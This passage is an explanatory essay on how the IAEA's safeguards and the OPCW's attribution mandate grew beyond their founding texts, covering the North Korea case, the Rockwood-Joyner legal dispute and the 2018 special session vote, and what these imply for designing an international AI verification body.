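# How the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates gained new powers, and what that implies for an international AI verification body

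## What the two agencies were first allowed to do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, send inspectors into countries to check whether governments keep their agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. This checking, called verification, draws on governments' declarations, inspections and other information. Both agencies have more power today than their founding documents clearly gave them. The IAEA gained wider inspection rights through the Additional Protocol of 1997, a separate agreement that binds only the states that accept it. In June 2018, by majority vote, the OPCW's members gave it the task of identifying who carried out chemical attacks in Syria.

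These histories are relevant to the design of an international body to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Its charter would have to set out what the body may do at the start and who must agree before it does more. The older agencies offer evidence on the second choice, but interpreting that evidence requires knowing how little each agency could do when it began.

### The IAEA and the model agreement of 1971

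The IAEA began work in 1957, mainly to spread the civilian use of nuclear energy. Its founding treaty, the Statute, also authorized it to run safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. These checks applied to material, equipment and facilities that the agency supplied or supervised, and to anything else only if the states concerned asked. A government that built a reactor from its own resources therefore did not have to accept inspections unless it had asked for safeguards.

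Where safeguards did apply, the Statute's wording was broad. Inspectors were to have "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involved the safeguarded items, as necessary to account for the material. Inspectors reported any breach to the Director General, who passed the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then had to call on the state to remedy the breach, and had to report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board could also cut off nuclear assistance.

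The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned this largely voluntary arrangement into a general duty. Each party without nuclear weapons had to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that put all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. The treaty left the details open, and a committee of IAEA member states worked them out between June 1970 and March 1971. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) describes the outcome as a set of compromises between governments that wanted different degrees of intrusion. In April 1971 the Board approved by consensus the model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number. An agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

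The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the agency has both the right and the obligation to see that safeguards apply to all of it. The procedures in the second half of the document give inspectors much narrower access. During a routine inspection, they have access "only to the strategic points specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements" and to the accounting records. The Subsidiary Arrangements are a technical annex that the agency and the state negotiate. A strategic point is a place, chosen while the agency studies a plant's design, where inspectors can take key measurements or install seals and cameras. Together, a plant's strategic points should provide all the information needed for safeguards under normal conditions.

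The reason for this design is that INFCIRC/153 treats safeguards chiefly as bookkeeping. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material for each plant or part of a plant, and the inspectors test the accounts against their own measurements. The figure they are after is

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory,

where the book inventory is the last physical stocktaking plus recorded additions minus recorded removals. Suppose a stocktaking finds 100 kilograms, and the records then show 20 kilograms coming in and 30 going out. The books stand at 90. If the next measurement finds 89, one kilogram needs explaining, and the agency has to state how accurate its figures are. The method is good at showing whether declared material has gone missing. Material that never entered the books changes neither side of the subtraction.

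INFCIRC/153 provides for three types of inspection. Ad hoc inspections mostly check the state's first report of its nuclear material and any changes since. Until the two sides have agreed on the strategic points, inspectors on these visits may go wherever the first report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. Routine inspections check the records and the declared stocks. They are subject to a yearly maximum for the country, to which each reactor or sealed store adds 50 inspector-days. The state may reject individual inspectors and is usually entitled to between a day's and a week's notice, although the agency may make some routine visits unannounced.

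The agency may seek a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine ones, when its information, including the state's explanations, is not adequate for it to do its job. The two sides must first consult, and the agency obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, it can report the state to the Security Council. The agency therefore had the power to look outside the declared sites from the beginning, but Rosenthal and colleagues recount that officials came to see using it as confrontational and thought it should be attempted only when the Director General could put a compelling case to the Board.

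Much else lay outside the system. Rosenthal and colleagues list the gaps:

- Inspectors had no routine way into undeclared buildings, including those that stood beside a declared one.
- The full procedures began only once uranium was pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so the agency learned little about earlier stages such as ore concentrate.
- A workshop making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, handled no nuclear material and did not have to appear in any declaration.
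- Countries that exported nuclear equipment had no duty under these agreements to report the sales.
- Until 1992 the standard rule asked for a new plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A government could all but finish a secret plant and still be within its agreement.

A state's declaration can be judged on correctness, whether what it declared is accurate, and on completeness, whether it declared everything it had to. Rosenthal and colleagues rate the system highly on correctness. They report no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement and credit the strength of the checks on declared stocks. But the agency had hardly checked for completeness, as the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991 showed. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute this partly to the text of the agreements and partly to how officials had applied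 it. The difference between these two causes matters for the later growth of the agency's powers, because inspectors can drop a cautious habit without a new treaty, but removing a limit written into an agreement requires changing the agreement.

The limits had some justification in 1970, because they kept the system affordable and concentrated inspectors on the material closest to a bomb. They were also among the concessions that secured states' agreement. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development and to ask only for the minimum information it needs.

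### The Chemical Weapons Convention

States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy any they have. The Convention created its own verification agency, the OPCW, and made every party a member, whereas the NPT had relied on an agency that already existed.

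Trapp, a chemist who advised on the negotiations and then worked for 13 years at the OPCW, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that a chemical weapon is any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers even substances that nobody has yet invented. Trapp notes that routine verification is narrower because it relies on lists of named chemicals. INFCIRC/153 similarly combines a broad obligation with a narrower set of regular checks.

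Each state must first declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and legitimate chemical activities that could pose a risk, such as production at certain industrial sites. Routine inspections then confirm the declared data and check whether activities at the declared sites comply with the Convention. Inspectors systematically monitor the destruction of weapons. For most other purposes, according to Trapp, the strict accounting used in nuclear safeguards does not suit chemistry, and the OPCW relies on something closer to risk assessment and spot checks.

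A state that suspects another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, regards this as the Convention's most significant provision. Under *Article IX*, states should first try to resolve doubts through consultation whenever possible, but they can request an inspection without doing so. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. An IAEA special inspection, by contrast, needs the state's agreement or a Board decision to press for access. However, the IAEA's own staff can initiate a special inspection, while the OPCW's staff must wait for a state to request a challenge inspection.

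The last type is the investigation of alleged use. Trapp gives its purpose as verifying whether someone has used chemical weapons "and if possible what their origin was". How far inspectors could go towards attribution, that is, towards identifying who was responsible, depended on the procedure. The International Peace Institute (2017), a research organization in New York, set out the position shortly before the 2018 vote:

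- In an investigation under Article IX, inspectors examine whether a state party has used a chemical weapon.
- In one under Article X, which deals with help for states under attack or threat, nothing requires them to identify those responsible.
- The Fact-Finding Mission in Syria, which the Director-General had set up, had no mandate to attribute responsibility at all.

The Convention therefore allowed for some attribution, but only under one procedure, and the inspectors in Syria were working under a different one.

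### Who decides

The 35-member Board of Governors holds most of the authority at the IAEA. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects 22 of the Board's members. The outgoing Board designates the others, starting with the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, a rule that favours the established nuclear states. The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting, but decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority. The General Conference approves the budget and any amendments to the Statute. It can discuss most other questions and make recommendations, but it decides only what the Statute assigns to it or the Board refers to it.

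At the OPCW the balance is reversed. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the principal organ is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. It may take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention" that a state party raises. It meets every year, and a third of the members can force a special session, normally within 30 days. On matters of substance it should seek consensus. If it can't reach consensus, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours for a last attempt, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

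The Executive Council supervises daily business. The Conference elects its 41 members for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. A majority in the Council is harder to reach because the Convention requires two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council has mostly worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* web page.

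Each agency also has a secretariat, a permanent staff under a Director General. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The IAEA's Board appoints its Director General with the General Conference's approval, and the Director General works under the Board's authority and control. At the OPCW, the Conference appoints the Director General on the Council's recommendation, and the Director General answers to both organs. Article VIII lets the Conference and the Council each delegate further functions to the OPCW's secretariat, so its role can grow.

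The secretariat supplies verified facts, and the political organs decide what those facts mean for a state's compliance. But Trapp finds the Convention vague about who makes the final decision. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to do it.

### Five ways a mandate can grow

An organization's mandate is what its members have authorized it to do. A mandate can grow in five ways, which differ most in whose consent they need.

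| Route | Who must agree | What an objecting state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | IAEA: two-thirds of the votes in the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. OPCW: a majority of all parties with none voting against, then ratification by all who voted in favour | IAEA: leave the agency. OPCW: vote no, which ends the matter |
| New optional agreement | Each state that is to be bound, and the agency | Decline to sign |
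| Vote of an existing organ | The majority that the charter sets for that organ | Vote against, and remain a member of a body with the new task |
| New reading of the existing text | Nobody formally, though the secretariat needs its governing organ to support the reading or let it pass | Dispute the reading before the organ, arbitrators or a court |
| Security Council order | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no permanent member against | Nothing, unless it holds a veto |

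The two agencies are not equally open to all five. The IAEA's inspection rights are set out in separate agreements with individual states, and INFCIRC/153 requires both parties to consent to any amendment. Even when the Board adds a substance to the Statute's definition of nuclear material, the addition applies under a state's agreement only once that state accepts it. A majority vote at the IAEA therefore cannot give inspectors new rights of entry. New powers have to come from optional agreements or new interpretations of the existing text, except in the rare case where the Security Council intervenes, as it did for Iraq in 1991.

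The OPCW has one treaty and one membership, so a vote of its Conference applies to every member at once. The difficulty is telling the first route from the third. A two-thirds majority can decide how to carry out the Convention, but changing the Convention requires an amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat. A state that loses a vote on a new task therefore has a strong reason to argue that the majority has in effect amended the treaty. The majority will answer that the treaty already covered the task, perhaps as an implied power, which is one the text does not mention but the organization needs to do its work.

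All five routes lead to mandate expansion, which is any increase in what an organization may do. Mission creep is the narrower case of expansion that the members did not knowingly authorize or can no longer control. One of these conditions can hold without the other. For example, governments may knowingly vote for a new investigative team and later be unable to assemble another two-thirds majority to end it.

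This distinction affects how far the precedents support fears of an unaccountable global authority. People with those fears worry that governments will consent to a modest inspectorate and some years later face a body with powers they would have refused at the outset. An agency that gets its new rights from each state's signature lends that worry little support. There is more reason for concern when officials find new rights in an old text and the members merely fail to object. The case of an outvoted state is harder to classify. The membership as a whole knowingly authorized the change, but this state did not consent, and its government may see the result as creep even if the majority followed the voting rules exactly.

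## How the IAEA drew more power from its existing agreements

In the years before the Additional Protocol, the IAEA became more intrusive in states that had signed no new agreement. Its staff and Board began to use neglected provisions of INFCIRC/153 and to read others more broadly. This started in late 1991, a few months after inspectors acting under a Security Council order had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

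A new interpretation of an existing agreement can take effect quickly because no parliament has to ratify it. But it is then harder to establish what each government agreed to. In 2014, for example, governments were still arguing about powers that the Board had affirmed in 1992.

### Special inspections and earlier design information

In November 1991 the Secretariat gave the Board a paper on two powers that it believed the agency already had. One was the power to conduct special inspections. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat believed the agency could conduct them at undeclared sites as well as declared ones. It listed several kinds of information that might justify a special inspection, including scientific journals, export reports, and information member states had gathered "through national means", meaning intelligence. The Director General, Hans Blix, also planned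 a small unit to assess such information continuously and judge whether states' declarations were complete.

The Secretariat asked the Board only to take note of these plans. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer from 1985 to 2013, explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that when the Board takes note of information, it acknowledges receiving it without approving or disapproving of it.

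The Board went further on special inspections. On 25 February 1992 it urged the agency to exercise all its rights in full, and reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections and seek access to additional information and locations. But it added that it expected such inspections to "only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues cannot tell what the Board meant by this. It may have expected few violations, or it may have wanted the agency to hold back even when it suspected one, which would limit the power the Board had just reaffirmed.

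The decision gave Blix recent political support for a procedure that officials had come to regard as confrontational, but it changed no legal text. Few governments objected, partly because the Secretariat had consulted them informally beforehand, but Pakistan reminded the Board that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that any change would have to be made state by state.

The second power was to obtain the designs of new plants earlier. States had not had to submit them until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Secretariat proposed that governments send preliminary designs as soon as they decided to build or modify a plant. Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt doubted that anyone could tell so early which information was relevant. India and Zaire thought the earliest information too trivial to be worth collecting. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states supply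 the information in stages, and the Secretariat revised its proposal along those lines.

The version that the Board approved in February 1992 kept the 180-day deadline but counted it back from the start of construction. A state now had to announce a new plant when it decided to build it, add details as the project advanced, and complete the agency's questionnaire by that deadline. A government that built in secret would therefore break the rule years earlier than before, and the agency could complain before any uranium arrived.

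This change took slightly more than reinterpretation, because the deadline was set in each state's Subsidiary Arrangements. The Board could call on governments to supply the information and ask them to adapt these annexes, but it could not rewrite one alone. The change required no new treaty, but each government still had to cooperate.

### Intelligence and environmental samples

The February decision did not mention intelligence from member states, although the Secretariat's paper had featured it prominently. Germany and Belgium complained immediately after the Board acted. Germany argued that the Director General had the authority and responsibility to use all information available to him, whatever its source, once his staff had critically assessed it. Belgium had proposed wording to that effect, but the Board had left it out. France maintained that the agreed text already allowed a request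 for a special inspection to rest on all available information. Others spoke only of "additional information". The chairman considered the matter closed, although governments still interpreted the decision differently.

The agency needed information from governments to know where to look. Blix had told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly for hidden plants. In Iraq, tips from governments had led one team to where Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment and another to documents about the weapons programme. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agency had been averse to outside information. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that officials had tacitly assumed intelligence services would report any violation they discovered. The services had not done so, even in the year before the war, when several governments were intercepting parts for Iraq's secret centrifuge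 programme.

At least one government had suspected Tarmiya, a site where Iraq was enriching uranium, before the war began. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip from that government at the time without much stronger evidence, because it would have needed to justify a special inspection.

Intelligence is risky for an agency that has to be impartial, because the governments best able to supply it have their own quarrels with the states under inspection. Blix acknowledged that someone might offer information for ulterior motives. He said the staff should examine every source critically and the Director General should decide whether the result justified a request. India was still warning about possible abuse in 1994. The Board's 1992 decision included no rule on the subject, and the agency settled its practice through the case of North Korea.

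Environmental sampling was the last of the early steps. Inspectors wipe surfaces in and around a plant to collect particles. Laboratory analysis of these particles can reveal work with nuclear material that the state has not declared. The agency first used the technique in Iraq. It then ran field trials in 12 countries as part of Programme 93+2, the review that also produced the first drafts of the Additional Protocol.

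The Secretariat's legal argument relied on a clause of INFCIRC/153 that lets inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The field trials therefore helped to satisfy the clause as well as showing whether sampling worked. India and China had questioned sampling on technical and legal grounds in 1994, but in June 1995 the Board took note of Blix's plan to introduce it and other measures that the Secretariat considered to be within its existing powers. The Board also urged states to cooperate.

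Under the new reading, inspectors could take samples wherever they already had access, whether on an inspection or on a visit to check a plant's design, which let them learn much more from those places. The Secretariat did not claim a right to sample anywhere else, and both sampling and routine access at other places would require new authority.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. The country had already been running significant nuclear plants without inspection, so the IAEA had to find out whether North Korea's first declaration was complete as well as correct. Ad hoc inspections began in mid-1992. At Yongbyon the government declared a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was in fact a large reprocessing plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

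According to the declaration, the reactor had discharged only a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and workers had reprocessed these in a single campaign, obtaining less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and wiped the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. The analysis indicated that there had been several campaigns. If so, the government had given a false account and might hold more plutonium than it had declared.

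The United States suspected that North Korea had unloaded a large amount of fuel from its reactor in 1989, perhaps the entire core. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near the reprocessing plant. They looked like stores for radioactive waste, and someone had apparently tried to disguise them. Samples of the waste would help show how much reprocessing had taken place, even if the agency found no plutonium there.

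North Korea refused access, saying the structures were military and had nothing to do with the plant. Blix then formally requested a special inspection. After North Korea refused again, he took the matter to the Board, where the Secretariat showed the American images. Rosenthal and colleagues say the Board reacted with essentially stunned silence.

On 25 February 1993 the Board resolved without a vote that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent", the wording in INFCIRC/153 for demanding access after a refusal. North Korea rejected this demand too and threatened to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, and reported the country to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, without success. The United States and North Korea then negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea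 was to freeze its plants at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision.

The agency based every step on the 1971 text, which it had become more willing to use. It found the contradiction through its own samples and used the intelligence to decide where to look next. The Board backed its demand despite the expectation that special inspections would be rare. By accepting that the agency had received and used American intelligence, the Board also settled in practice the question it had passed over a year earlier.

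The case was a fairly easy test of the agency's power to find hidden plants. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the suspicious activities had all taken place at or next to declared facilities. Inspectors were already visiting Yongbyon, and the glove boxes they wiped there would have held no particles from a reprocessing plant in another part of the country.

A bolder reading of the agreement also could not get inspectors into a site if the state refused. The agency had much the same legal powers in South Africa at about the same time, but the government there cooperated. In September 1991 the agency's members had asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete, again under an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement. The government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples. They investigated an abandoned facility outside the fence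 of a nuclear site and a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert. Their questions contributed to the government's decision to disclose, in 1993, that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

### Rockwood and Joyner on undeclared material

Both cases rested on the assumption that a comprehensive safeguards agreement entitles the agency to check that a state has declared all its nuclear material. Rockwood argues that these agreements always gave the agency that right. She points to its obligation under INFCIRC/153 to see that safeguards apply to "all" peaceful nuclear material. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to material the state had reported, and the drafters explicitly rejected this. In her view, the agency's twenty-year focus on declared material was a habit with no legal basis.

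She also notes that the members went on to ask for completeness checks in South Africa in 1991 and in North Korea in 1993, before the agency had begun to consider an additional protocol. The duty therefore cannot come from the Protocol. She says the Protocol was still needed because the older agreements supplied few tools for carrying out that duty. In training material from PNNL, a US national laboratory, she also acknowledges that the agency's authority fell short of what states expected of it after Iraq.

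Daniel Joyner, a legal scholar, had been defending the opposite view since at least 2012, when he debated Iran's agreement with Christopher Ford. Joyner held that the legal standard required only that Iran's declared material remain in peaceful use, regardless of any undeclared material. The title of Ford's (2012) reply, *"All" materials means all materials*, sums up his answer. Joyner made his case more fully in *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law.

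Joyner's argument starts from a phrase that Rockwood does not discuss. Under the clause about "all" material, safeguards will apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and those terms describe how to check that a declaration is correct. The only procedure for anything else is the special inspection. Joyner finds it absurd to suppose the drafters required the agency to check both correctness and completeness but gave it the means to check only correctness. He concludes that the agency's authority extends exactly as far as its procedures.

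Joyner also cites evidence of what people believed at the time. David Fischer's 1997 official history of the IAEA describes the 1971 system as largely an audit of the state's accounts. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency's legal office before he became Director General, recalled that for decades the agency was expected only to verify what states had declared. Joyner considers the Board's decisions of the early 1990s irrelevant because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and one state, and one party's governing body cannot decide what a treaty means for the other.

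His last argument is that if the agency could already demand entry anywhere in a country, accepting the Additional Protocol would have the absurd effect of reducing the agency's rights, because the Protocol limits access.

That argument fails against Rockwood's actual position. She claims that the agency has a duty to check completeness and admits that its means of access are limited. In the last round of his earlier exchange with Joyner, *IAEA Legal Standards*, Ford likewise objected when Joyner credited him with a theory of unlimited authority. Joyner also understates the special inspection. He presents it as a cooperative procedure that requires the state's permission, although the passage he quotes from Fischer includes the Board's power to insist.

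His point about the Board is much harder to answer, because the Secretariat had already made it. In March 1995 the Secretariat told the Board that safeguards agreements have two parties, that the agency alone could not interpret them, and that it should not read more authority into them than they clearly implied. The Board's decisions still carry some legal weight, because under the general law of treaties, later practice helps to fix the meaning of a text when it shows that the parties agree. A government that accepted the Board's reading for twenty years has a weak case for rejecting it afterwards, but one that objected from the beginning has a better case.

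The two lawyers disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that the agency may use a special inspection to pursue undeclared material, so the North Korean case does not settle their dispute. They disagree about whether the staff may look for signs of such material on their own initiative, and whether the agency may withhold a favourable conclusion from a state until the state has answered the staff's questions. Both points had immediate consequences for Iran, which had no Protocol in force when the lawyers wrote.

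Governments mostly avoided the question, so the negotiating record does not settle it. The second volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck 2010), prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, traces the issue through the Board's records. In February 1995 the Secretariat set out two possible readings. Under the first, a duty to verify completeness implies the powers needed to do it. Under the second, the duty may exist, but each power must be explicit. The Secretariat went through its proposals one by one and marked those that seemed to need new authority, without choosing between the two readings in principle.

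Egypt preferred the restrictive reading of the agreements. Spain wanted to interpret them according to their purpose and suggested that the Board or the General Conference might issue an interpretative declaration. The European Union and the Group of 77, which represents developing countries, held that measures beyond the existing agreements required new authority. The United States favoured new legal commitments partly because they would avoid a debate over the exact limits of the agency's existing powers. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck conclude that the question was fundamental but "received relatively little debate". Everyone could proceed as if new authority were necessary and avoid a long dispute that might not have settled the question.

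They also observe that some of the Board's actions suggest the agency might already have been able to apply the Protocol's measures without it. But the Protocol's existence, they write, suggests otherwise, "politically, if not also legally". In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), Joyner took this as clear support for his reading.

The passage supports him on access, since governments that spent years negotiating new rights of entry evidently did not think the agency could rely on already having them. But it concerns the Protocol's measures, not the purpose of the older agreements. On that question, the first volume of the same review supports Rockwood. Rosenthal and colleagues state there that the basic undertakings of INFCIRC/153 cover both correctness and completeness. The Board took the same view in March 1995, saying that the safeguards system should provide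 for verification of both, though at the same meeting it declined to decide on the legal basis of any particular measure.

On this evidence, the agency has a duty to consider whether a declaration is complete. In a state without a Protocol, it can do this by analysing information, taking samples in places it already visits and, as a last resort, demanding a special inspection, but it has no general right to inspect other places.

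### Planning inspections from the whole state

Until the 1990s the IAEA planned and evaluated its work plant by plant. Under what it later called the state-level concept, analysts combine all the relevant information they have about a state, assess its nuclear programme as a whole, and plan inspections from that assessment. Rockwood traces this approach to the 1995 measures that the Secretariat considered within its existing powers, and she regards it as the most significant of them.

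At first the concept mainly reduced the burden on states. In 2002 the Secretariat presented to the Board a scheme called integrated safeguards, for countries whose declarations it had concluded were both correct and complete. For example, the used fuel from a power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium contains plutonium, but nobody can put that plutonium in a bomb without first separating it. If the agency is satisfied that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times. The Board took note of the scheme, and the Secretariat put it into effect.

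The agency first used the name "state-level concept" in a 2005 report to the Board, where it said it would eventually extend the approach to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It repeated this intention in a 2010 strategic plan. Its workload was growing while its safeguards budget was not, so it wanted to put its inspectors where they mattered most. Some governments saw this as a change to the bargain, because uniform rules for each type of plant treat all countries alike, whereas inspections based on an assessment of the country can mean fewer visits for one state and more for another, depending on the staff's judgement.

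Russia challenged the concept in 2012, and other states shared some of its concerns. Rockwood found this surprising, since Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. At that year's General Conference, the critics warned that the agency might make subjective or political judgements about countries. They wanted the Secretariat to define terms such as "safeguards-relevant information". They also asked what authority it had to apply the concept when neither the Board nor the General Conference had approved it.

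In August 2013, at the General Conference's request, Director General Yukiya Amano delivered an 11-page report on how safeguards had evolved and how the staff developed an approach for each state. The Secretariat again asked the Board only to take note of the report. Many members supported it, but others remained suspicious, and Amano promised to prepare a supplementary document in consultation with member states.

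Rockwood, who had spent her career on the Secretariat's side, suspects some critics of using the concept to reopen the settlement of the 1990s. A few argued that the agency could follow up signs of undeclared material but had no right to search for them. She answers with a story Blix told in 1995 about a person who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to see there. But she also acknowledges that the Secretariat had not seemed open enough, and that this had fed the distrust.

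Whether the state-level concept is mission creep depends on what counts as consent. Since 2006 the General Conference had passed resolutions urging the Secretariat to use state-level approaches, so members can hardly claim that it acted without their knowledge. But the Board had only taken note in 2002 and again in 2013, which is not the same as approving. The Secretariat treated the absence of objection as permission to continue. When relations worsened, critics could correctly point out that nobody had ever voted for the concept.

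The agency now looks for signs of undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, whether or not the state has accepted the Additional Protocol. However, its policy is to report that a state has no undeclared material only when the Protocol's measures provide additional assurance. A state that refuses the Protocol can still turn inspectors away from places that its older agreement does not open to them, but it does not receive that conclusion, which is the agency's most favourable.

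## How a majority vote gave the OPCW the task of naming attackers

On 27 June 2018, in The Hague, 82 OPCW member states voted to have the Secretariat identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Another 24 voted against and 26 abstained. The decision still applied to all 193 members, whereas a government that dislikes the Additional Protocol can decline to sign it. The same day, Russia, Syria and India protested that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not allow the decision.

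Many states in the majority presented the vote as a way to restore a lost capability. An earlier body had named attackers in Syria until Russia used its Security Council veto to end that body's work seven months before the vote.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission was already investigating in Syria, but only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. The International Peace Institute traces even this limited role to the Director-General's "inherent power" to send a mission after serious allegations if he or she thinks it necessary to uphold the treaty's purpose. By February 2015 the mission had concluded with high confidence that chlorine was being used as a weapon, repeatedly and systematically.

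On 7 August 2015 the Security Council added the missing step, identifying the attackers, by creating the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015) records a unanimous vote, which included Russia. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, the Fact-Finding Mission first determined that an incident involved, or probably involved, chemical weapons. The mechanism then had to identify, as far as it could, the people, groups or governments that had carried out the attack, organized it, sponsored it or otherwise taken part.

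The Council reminded Syria that it had a binding duty to cooperate. This included giving investigators access to any place, person or material they had reasonable grounds to consider relevant. The Council set up the mechanism for one year and kept the power to extend it.

The mechanism assigned responsibility for six attacks, which the OPCW's members later listed in their June decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). The mechanism blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for the other two.

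The short mandate disrupted the mechanism's work even before Russia turned against it. In 2016 the Council was slow to extend the mandate, and Uruguay's ambassador later recalled that the investigators had been unable to work for about six months. Many experienced staff left. On 24 October 2017, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for another one-year extension, but Russia vetoed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* summarizes the debate. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted to read the mechanism's report on Khan Shaykhun, due two days later, before deciding whether to extend the mandate. Britain's ambassador replied that tying the mandate to the report was itself a way of politicizing the investigation.

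The report blamed Syria. Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial reform of the mechanism, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. On 16 November, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the mandate, and a rival draft from Bolivia also failed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. The next evening, a few hours before the mandate expired, Japan proposed a 30-day extension so that the talks could continue. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the mandate could be extended if the Council first corrected the mechanism's fundamental flaws, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017).

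The mechanism's mandate had an end date, so Russia could end the mechanism just by stopping the Council from extending the mandate. Russia could not have assembled a majority to abolish it.

### The special session

Russian vetoes also defeated several attempts in the Security Council to start a new investigation. On 18 May 2018 a French-led coalition of 34 countries called instead for a special session of the OPCW's Conference (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Eleven governments, including Britain, France and the United States, made the formal request at the end of the month. More than 64 states supported it, meeting the Convention's requirement of one third of the members.

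The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, had encouraged the idea. In a speech in London that May, he said there might be good reasons to clarify the OPCW's role in attribution. He thus publicly favoured a larger mandate for his own staff, although he was due to leave office in July. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also suggested in his disarmament agenda that investigations should become the OPCW's job as its membership became nearly universal.

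Britain circulated its first draft on 13 June and then revised it substantially, according to SWP (2018), a German research institute on international affairs. Members voted two weeks after first seeing a text. India complained that the consultations were incomplete, and Malaysia's ambassador later called the decision a "rushed job".

Delegates from 152 states attended. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) shows that nine of those states, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria, voted against the agenda. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British text. None got more than 23 votes in favour, and at least 76 states voted against each. Russia and China withdrew their draft decision in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British draft passed.

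The opposition extended beyond Syria's allies. India voted against all five amendments and then against the decision. Botswana opposed three of the amendments and the decision. The Philippines, Namibia and Uganda also voted against the decision, and none of the three had backed any of the amendments. The five permanent members of the Security Council split three to two, with Russia and China against, so the same proposal would have failed in the Council, where each has a veto.

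*Chemical weapons*, McLeish's review of events in 2018, adds 26 abstentions to the official count, but these did not affect the outcome. Only yes and no votes count towards the two-thirds majority, and there were 106 of them, so 71 in favour were enough. Russia later pointed out, correctly, that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. This was an objection to the voting rule, which all the members had accepted when they joined.

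It is less clear whether the chairman made the required last attempt at consensus before the vote. Alexander Orakhelashvili, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, found nothing definite about it in the session's documents. When he asked the OPCW, its public affairs office replied only that the members had followed all rules and procedures. His argument in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020) does not depend on this point, because he thinks the decision would be unlawful even if the vote had followed the correct procedure.

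### What the members adopted

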